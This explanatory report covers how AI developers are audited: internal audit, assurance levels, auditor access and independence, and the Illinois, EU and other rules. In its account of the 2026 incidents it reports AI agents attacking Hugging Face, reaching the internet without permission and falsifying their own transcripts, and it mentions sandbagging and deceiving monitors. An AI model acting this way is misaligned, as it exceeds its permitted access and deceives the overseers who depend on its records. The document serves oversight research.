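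The pace of AI development is a harder problem to solve. Internal auditors in other industries usually return to high-risk areas once a year and to low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a year-old finding may predate a company's last three major models. They suggest rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, and software that checks some controls continuously. But even a rapid review would have been far too slow for the OpenAI tests that resumed on 7 July 2026, when agents found a new way onto the internet by the next day. Auditors can't monitor such tests themselves, but they can check beforehand that somebody will be watching and has the power to stop them.

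### Auditing one claim, step by step

Suppose a developer's policy is that only forty authorised employees can copy the weights of its newest model. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor and the security team first agree on what the claim means. "Copying" has to include making a backup and giving another account permission to download the file. Otherwise the claim could be true while the weights were still exposed.

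Next, the auditor lists every place where the weights are stored. The security team's list has eleven places, but the auditor works independently from cloud bills, backup schedules and records of where training runs saved their files, and finds fourteen. The three missing from the team's list are a forgotten backup, a machine that a partner uses for testing, and an old server where somebody left a copy last spring. To confirm that the files match without opening them, the auditor has the computers calculate a short code from each file's contents, since identical files give identical codes.

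The auditor then pulls the access records directly from the fourteen storage systems, because a summary from the security team could contain the mistakes the audit is meant to find. In total, 71 accounts can read at least one copy:

- 40 belong to the named staff.
- 6 belong to people who have moved to other jobs in the company.
- 18 belong to administrators who can give themselves access.
- 7 belong to programs and not to people.

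The seven program accounts matter most. The password for one of them is in a shared folder that 200 other engineers can open, so at least 240 people can copy the weights.

The auditor can examine all 71 accounts, but the log of past copying has 20,000 entries, so the auditor checks a random sample. Each entry should have an approval and a reason. If 5% of the entries had no approval, a sample of 59 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Finding no unapproved entries in a sample of 59 is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 1 entry in 20 lacks approval.

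A clean sample does almost nothing to rule out a single theft. If one of the 20,000 entries recorded a stolen copy, the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Random sampling can detect sloppy habits, but to find a careful insider the auditor has to search for suspicious patterns, such as very large transfers at odd hours or copying by people who were about to resign.

So far the auditor has only read records. The auditor now tests whether the controls work by trying to make an unauthorised copy. The chair of the audit committee gives written permission, and very few people know about the test. The auditor places a dummy file, with the size and label of real weights but nothing useful inside, in several of the storage places. The auditor then logs in with an ordinary engineer's account, takes the password from the shared folder and tries to send the dummy files to a machine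 outside the company's network. The main storage system blocks the attempt and an alarm goes off. The copy from the old server succeeds, and nobody calls about it.

The auditor rates this finding as high, since stolen weights can't be recovered and any of 200 engineers could have used the route. In Gomez and colleagues' sample report, each finding has a rating, a likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and the name of whoever must fix it. Managers may dispute the rating, and the report should then record their reasons beside it, but they should not be able to remove the finding.

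The auditor tells the security team about a hole this serious at once, rather than waiting for a committee meeting. The directors still get the full report, including the finding that the hole arose because nobody was responsible for keeping the list of storage places complete. Deleting the old copy and changing the password would close this hole, but to prevent another, someone has to be responsible for the list, and a program has to search regularly for copies that aren't on it.

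Some weeks after the managers report that the work is finished, the auditor rebuilds the list of storage places and repeats the copying attempt from a different account. Companies often skip this step or rely on a manager's report instead. A test like this after the first Claude Code leak might have prevented the second.

A perfect audit result would still leave some risks. Any of the forty could copy the weights. The chat group that used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission never had the model's weights, so this audit could have found nothing wrong while the group was using it.

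### Which developers have such a team?

Anthropic has an internal audit team, at least for its finances. One job advert, Anthropic's *Head of Business Controls*, is for someone to join that team and lead its work on financial controls as the company heads towards a stock market listing. A second, Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX*, concerns the computer systems behind the accounts. (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law under which listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting.) Neither advert shows that the team audits safety. Some of the skills would transfer to safety audits, since checking who can alter the accounting system is much like checking who can copy the model weights.

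Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft presumably have internal auditors, though these may not look at AI risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, including internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, because it places its framework under its ordinary governance, "including independent internal audit". Anthropic scored 25% for promising some independent validation and internal compliance reviews, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. Seven companies scored zero: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised independent internal audits, but only of whether staff comply with its policy, which would not show whether the policy works.

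These scores measure written promises. A company with excellent auditors could score zero because its framework doesn't mention them, and Microsoft's one sentence doesn't establish that anybody has audited its AI safety work. Even so, the scores show a gap at OpenAI, whose framework gives the board no internal audit team to tell it when to overrule management. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations, and 90% for a board committee that can reverse management's decisions, but that committee gets its information from OpenAI's leadership.

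Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, which is that its Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the company's safety policy and approves decisions about developing and releasing models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs with the people who take risks or with those who challenge them. If the officer belongs to both groups, an independent check on the officer's work becomes more important.

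Several companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, found that the new versions were fuller but sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits". Its recommendations included an independent audit at Google DeepMind and a way of auditing Meta's framework. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and reducing their risks, and must also approve their release. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework of their own that an auditor could check them against.

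The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to the three lines model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, supporting and monitoring the most serious risks, and for "assurance", meaning evidence that the company's controls work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Gomez and colleagues add that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code does not specify how a company should organise or staff this work, so a signatory may set up an internal audit team but doesn't have to.

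### Evidence from companies and hospitals

Most research on the effects of internal audit comes from accounting. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) compared companies whose internal audit teams differed in quality, judged by factors such as training, experience and independence. Companies with better teams showed fewer signs of earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to reach a desired profit. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found that misconduct by senior managers was less likely at companies with better teams, even after controlling for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the external auditors.

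Ege's result is the more relevant of the two for AI developers because it concerns the behaviour of the people who might want to hide a risk. However, the causation may run the other way, since honest executives may be more willing to pay for good auditors. Both papers also compare better teams with worse ones, so they don't show what happens when a company with no internal auditors appoints some, which is the decision many AI developers face.

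Schuett cites further studies that link internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Schuett also cites a study that found internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Perceived risk is a doubtful measure of success, because a superficial audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the actual risk.

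Researchers have tested one kind of audit in many randomised trials in health care. In "audit and feedback", somebody compares what doctors or nurses do, such as how often they prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, with a standard and tells them the result. Because the trials assign audits at random, the results can't be explained by better hospitals choosing to take part. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has pooled these trials in successive editions of *Audit and feedback*. On average, practice improves modestly, but the effect varies a great deal between trials.

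These trials support one part of the argument for internal audit: people who learn that their work falls short of a standard tend to improve it somewhat. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Doctors prescribe drugs every day, which gives them many chances to improve and researchers many decisions to count, whereas an AI developer may have to decide whether to halt a dangerous test only a few times a year. Audit and feedback also does not require an independent team that reports to a board.

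There is very little evidence on whether internal audit reduces accidents. Schuett does not list fewer accidents among its benefits, and the accounting studies do not measure accidents. Part of the reason is that detecting an effect on rare events takes a lot of data. Suppose that 1 company in 100 has a severe accident each year and that a good internal audit team would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 years of company records with such a team and another 4,700 without. A dozen frontier developers would take centuries to produce that many. Researchers could count more frequent events, such as near misses or faults that come back after a repair, but they would then have to show that these predict severe accidents.

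A good internal audit team would probably make an AI developer's staff somewhat better at following the company's rules. Any figure for how much it would reduce catastrophic accidents would be a guess.

### Can employees audit their employer?

The main objection to internal audit is that the auditors' salaries, shares and careers depend on the company they criticise. At an AI developer, a finding that delays a release could reduce the value of the auditor's own shares. Executives can also put pressure on auditors without giving an improper order, by praising the accommodating ones, answering the others slowly, and letting everyone know who is holding up the launch.

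Defenders reply that auditors answer to the directors, who can protect them from the executives. The profession's standards also call for outside reviewers to assess the audit team from time to time. Ege's findings fit this reply, since his measure of audit quality included independence, but they cannot prove that independence explains the results.

Reporting to the board protects an auditor from a chief executive who wants to suppress a finding, but not when the directors are just as keen on the release. Gomez and colleagues mention that auditors are difficult to keep independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders, where directors may struggle to oppose the founder. The outside reviews are useful, but they check whether the audit team follows professional standards, so a reviewer could approve the team's methods without learning whether the weights are safe.

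An auditor's independence matters less when the fault is an oversight, as many of the faults behind the leaks and break-ins were. Nobody at Anthropic wanted its test environments to be open to the internet or its unpublished files to be public. An auditor who found either problem would have been helping the executives, and would have needed time and access more than the courage to challenge them. Independence matters much more when executives would rather not know about a problem, such as when an auditor concludes that the tests of a nearly finished model were too weak to justify its release.

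The objection is therefore a good reason for the public not to rely on internal auditors alone, but not for a company to do without them. Their reports normally stay inside the company, so outsiders can't tell whether a report was candid or whether anyone acted on it. BP's own auditors had reported problems at its Texas City refinery before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

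## What does an external audit involve, and what access and independence does it need?

An external audit gives outsiders a reason to believe a company's claims, which an internal audit can't easily do. In the design Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, an external auditor verifies a frontier developer's claims about safety and security. The auditor also judges the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

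An auditor who only verified claims could approve a badly run company. If a developer truthfully said that four hundred employees could copy its weights, the auditor would confirm the claim even though the security was poor.

Brundage and colleagues limit audits to harms traceable to what a company did or failed to do. The four categories are deliberate misuse of its models, unintended model behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The audits exclude broader changes, such as AI's effect on the economy.

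### Why audit the whole company?

An audit can be accurate about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it can happen when auditors examine only the most visible model. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so an audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed that model.

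A company may also change a system after the auditors have tested it, for example by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool. Sometimes parts that are safe separately are dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request may still help with it if someone splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. And if a company protects its public service well but leaves its weights easy to steal, auditors who tested only the public service would overestimate its security.

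In an external audit, auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how people at the company make decisions. They would check the hardware partly because records of computing time can reveal a training run that nobody told them about.

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they arise, and using software to watch for changes in the systems customers use. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, so a certificate for one version of a model would not automatically cover the next.

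A team that tries to cover all of this in one audit may do it superficially, which is one reason the same proposal includes a scale for how thorough an audit was.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high level could still find that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The table gives the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, with their rough cost estimates.

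| Level | Length | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | A partial view inside important models, samples of logs and training records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
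| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

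At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests on one system but otherwise largely rely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

AAL-2 auditors still read what the company gives them, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results. They look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming in tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff whether decisions follow the written rules. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, if the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors.

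At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. Several accredited firms take part, and someone other than the company funds the audit. AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think such audits might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check each other's conclusions, inspectors could take chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power.

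If a developer says only forty employees can copy its weights, AAL-1 auditors would probably read the access policy, ask a manager about it and report the answer. AAL-2 auditors would check access records from some of the storage systems, but could miss a forgotten copy on an old server outside their sample. AAL-3 auditors could search every system on an ongoing basis. AAL-4 auditors should find the extra copy even if managers had altered the logs to hide it.

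### Which level do audits reach today?

As of January 2026, few assessments had reached AAL-1, and none had reached a higher level. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first to reach it was by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards.

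Most outside evaluators had much less access, usually the same as ordinary customers. Even those given better access rarely got a model more than a few weeks before its release, and some evaluators had only days to test it. Companies limited how many questions evaluators could send, or changed a model during the tests without telling them, which made earlier results useless. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

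They propose AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it and it gives the public more than the company's own assurances. They want AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, because new risks tend to appear first at these companies and an AAL-1 audit reveals little about a company beyond the one system it covers. This group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the best available. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if somebody invested heavily in the technology.

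The 2026 break-ins support the view that AAL-1 is only a starting point. Anthropic wrongly believed that its partner's test environments had no internet connection. If an AAL-1 auditor had asked about this, Anthropic would probably have given an honest but wrong answer. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the connection if the audit's sample had included tests that partners ran.

The levels are still a proposal, and nobody has measured how many faults an audit at each level would find. Several people who wrote it also work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became normal. But the proposal makes fairly modest claims about what audits can do, and it would bar much of what these organisations now accept from developers.

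### How much do auditors need to see?

Evaluators classify access by how much of a model they can see. With black-box access, they can only send it questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights and all the model's internal calculations. Auditors may also need "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

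Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit may need both white-box and outside-the-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises their case against relying on black-box access. Auditors with only black-box access can try a limited number of questions, and they choose them based on their own assumptions about what might go wrong. They may also misunderstand why a model gave a particular answer, because they know too little about its design.

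A model could pass a large test and still give many dangerous answers in use. If auditors send it 10,000 typical questions and get no dangerous answers, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such questions would produce one (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A service that receives 10 million such questions a day could still give nearly 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The test is even weaker evidence of how the model would respond to attackers, because they don't ask typical questions.

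With deeper access, auditors can test a version of the model without its safety training to learn how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. They can also retrain the model, as someone with a stolen copy might, to see how easily the safeguards can be removed.

Black-box access is close to useless for assessing the risk of leaks, because querying a model doesn't show who can copy its weights. The most useful evidence comes from access logs, records of past incidents and conversations with staff. White-box access matters much more for judging what a model can do than for judging how well the company guards it.

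Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the company. A developer that sees them can train its next model on them, and that model will do well on the test without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often refuse to promise not to do this. The researchers want auditors to run tests where the company can't watch, and to plant distinctive data among the questions so that they can later tell whether a model was trained on them.

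### Can auditors get access without creating new leaks?

If the developer with forty authorised employees let five auditors download the weights, an eighth more people could leak them or have their passwords stolen. In April 2026, people used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission after getting in partly through the access of someone who worked for a contractor.

Hurel and colleagues work at or with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which organised three workshops on this problem with Google's support. They list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

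- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- a way round its safety measures
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has finished

They then rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending the model questions to reaching the computers that run it. They argue that developers should match the precautions to the access. For example, someone who only reads test results doesn't need the same controls as someone who can change the weights.

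The precautions follow ordinary security principles. Auditors get only the access their task requires, for only as long as it takes, and the company plans on the assumption that an intruder will get in somewhere. Brundage and colleagues describe several such precautions. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on laptops that it monitors. One auditor can examine security while another examines the model, so that neither sees everything. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit those secrets.

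Software may eventually let auditors test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes such software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on specially protected chips. The trials so far have covered only small systems that customers don't use.

RUSI based its ratings on the judgement of 39 experts, so nobody knows how much an audit raises the risk of a leak. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate that risk, because it gives them a respectable reason to keep auditors out. Auditors can check who has access to the weights without opening them, so a developer can't easily cite security as a reason to stop an auditor from reading its access logs on a monitored laptop.

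### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

If a developer chooses its own auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps a little, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose barring auditing firms from depending heavily on one client or selling consulting to the companies they audit. In other industries, regulators often start to worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income. A firm that audits only frontier developers would struggle to stay below those levels because there are few such developers.

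Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for a frontier developer and still own shares in it. Excluding all of them would worsen the shortage of auditors. The proposal therefore bars only the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, and requires everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could still help with a narrow technical question.

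A more thorough solution is to have someone other than the developer pay. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could collect the fees in a common fund, the industry could pay a levy, or business customers could share the cost. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, because very few studies have compared them, but they wanted progress on an alternative by the end of 2026. One of the few studies is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose or paid them.

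Even an auditor who takes no money from the company depends on it for access, and a developer can decide not to invite a critical evaluator back. Changing who pays the auditor will not fix this unless the auditor also has a right of access. Standard contracts could provide that right, along with a quick way to settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues also say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report it, as financial auditors may do.

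### Who decides what the public can read?

Some audit findings should stay private. A description of an unfixed flaw in a developer's security would help a thief, and a detailed account of how a model assists with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But if the developer can remove anything it calls confidential from the report, it can also remove findings that embarrass it.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary of what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how confident they were, with a statement from the auditors that the summary is fair. The company could correct mistakes and add its objections to the record. If the company and the auditors disagreed about what to remove, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide.

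METR has tried part of this with Anthropic. It read an unredacted version of one of the company's safety documents and told the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This works well where the public trusts the auditor, and it places little burden on the company.

### What the developers' own association says

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include several frontier developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety work and corporate governance "but do not replace" them. Employees know their own systems best, while outsiders bring independence and specialist knowledge.

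The forum describes three roles for outsiders. They can check the developer's tests, for example by repeating them or by asking whether a quiz on microbiology measures the ability to make a biological weapon. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. They can also help the developer design and run tests that it lacks the expertise or staff to do alone.

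Brundage and colleagues agree that audits should not replace internal safety work. An external auditor who visits for a few months won't always be there to stop a dangerous test. The two proposals differ over who controls the outside review. In the forum's version, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they may examine, and give them only the minimum information they need. In an audit, the auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the investigation if they found something worrying.

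The forum's third use also creates a conflict of interest that the forum doesn't discuss. An organisation that helps to design a developer's tests and later audits that developer will be judging tests it helped to write. The forum's document leaves broader auditing aside, so the forum's members can follow all of it without letting anyone examine their security or their boards' decisions.

### A worked case: METR and Redwood at OpenAI

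After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators found and how they worked. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

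The investigators received more data with each visit, starting with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning). By the end of the first visit they had about 285, but wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They asked for a much broader set, but OpenAI said this would take substantial additional time, so the investigators continued with what they had.

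On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They took a random sample of the messages agents had left for each other and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them roughly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable agent behind six more.

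The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the extra data, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case they saw was a small experiment. If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first planned, the public would not have learned this from it. The transcript check is also a good example of what an auditor should do, because it turned a vague worry about missing evidence into a number that OpenAI could respond to.

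The investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR says it can't rule out that they lied. METR had little choice, given the time, but an auditor would normally avoid using a model to analyse an attack that the same model took part in. A model from another developer would have shared fewer of the attackers' weaknesses, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read the transcripts.

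METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free model credits worth about $400,000, which is as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost. METR used the credits to analyse OpenAI's own data, so they are less worrying than a payment it could have spent on something else.

METR's need to keep working with developers is a bigger concern. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They say they stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much those decisions softened the report.

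OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It let the investigators quote 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and they had to paraphrase the rest. It also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This statement is much like the one Brundage and colleagues recommend, but no arbitrator backed it.

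| Part of an external audit | Did the investigation include it? |
|---|---|
| Use non-public information | Yes. It used unredacted transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, but the team could not search OpenAI's systems or question the main model |
| Verify the company's claims | In part. The team tested whether the data was complete, but did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident |
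| Judge practices against a standard | No. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope |
| Cover the whole company | No. It covered the agents in one set of tests |
| Examine how the company responded | No. OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope |
| Check the repairs | No. OpenAI's planned repairs were also out of scope |

METR never called this an audit, and it is unusually detailed as a study of how the agents behaved. The access went beyond AAL-1 in one way, because the investigators received detailed records of a past incident, which auditors would normally see only from AAL-2 upwards. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received a warning and decided that the tests could continue. An auditor would most want to know about that decision, but none of the seven agreed questions covered it, even though it fell within the dates OpenAI chose.

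METR had taken a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published on 19 May 2026 after working with four companies. METR cites the report when it warns that AI agents have much worse judgement than human experts and often break rules and act deceptively on hard tasks. Working with several companies can show whether a problem is common across the industry, which an investigation of one incident can't do. It also helps good solutions spread between developers.

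The broader approach can still miss problems that the companies have not noticed. By 19 May, Anthropic's models had already broken into outside organisations without anyone at Anthropic knowing. Within days, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. To find such problems early, auditors would need to search the logs themselves and continue after publishing their report.

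## Which audits do laws and agreements now require?

No American law yet requires frontier developers to undergo an external audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, from 1 January 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice have agreed to let outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

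### Illinois

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning.

The law requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a frontier model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model but few customers could therefore avoid an audit. It would still have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but the law's main penalties apply only to large developers.

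From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must address catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

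The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The second requirement extends the law to unreleased research models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with these duties. The auditor has to explain any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. When assessing that power, an auditor could ask who may stop a dangerous test and on what grounds.

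The law gives auditors a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues wanted roughly this arrangement, with broad access for auditors and limits on what they can take away.

The rules on independence are weaker. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether gifts such as the free model credits that OpenAI gave METR would count.

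Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency may also ask for the report, but the developer can redact their copies on the same grounds. No arbitrator settles disputes over redactions.

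The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company commits a violation if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. These are small sums for companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity would probably deter them more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four Assurance Levels would cost $1 million or more, so a company might pay less for skipping its first audit than for a moderately thorough one.

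The law doesn't set a deadline for finishing the first audit. Even if auditors begin promptly in January 2028, about 18 months will have passed since Pritzker signed the bill. If developers keep releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues estimated, each will have released about five in that time.

### Which incidents must developers report in Illinois?

Illinois requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The audit doesn't directly cover this duty. An auditor would look at incidents only as they relate to the framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

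The definition covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could discover that a foreign government had copied its best model the day before and not have to report it under this part of the definition. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, the state would most need to know about the theft before anyone was hurt.

Loss of control of a model also counts only if someone dies or is injured. None of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so most would probably have gone unreported. Another part of the definition, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their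 own records during the July attack, but lawyers could dispute whether that would qualify.

### California and New York

Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025. Those two laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from relying on documents developers write about themselves to independent verification.

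California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California and New York can both fine a developer that breaks its published promises. But a regulator that has only the company's own documents may not learn about a broken promise unless an employee, a journalist or a victim reveals it.

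Some state bills concern standards for auditors (California's SB 813), a register of them (California's AB 1405), or a study of licensing them (Virginia's HB 797). A register would let customers and regulators see who claims to be qualified, and a licence could be taken away from an auditor who approved anything for a fee. The Illinois law provides for neither and requires only that auditors show they are competent, have access to experts in frontier model safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

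### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it at the time. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose large-scale risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

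Each signatory must name the kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and it grows as the company's models become more capable. The security duty ends when the company publishes a model's weights, and it doesn't apply to a model weaker than one anybody can already download.

The Code is much stricter than Illinois law about thefts. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if nobody was hurt. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

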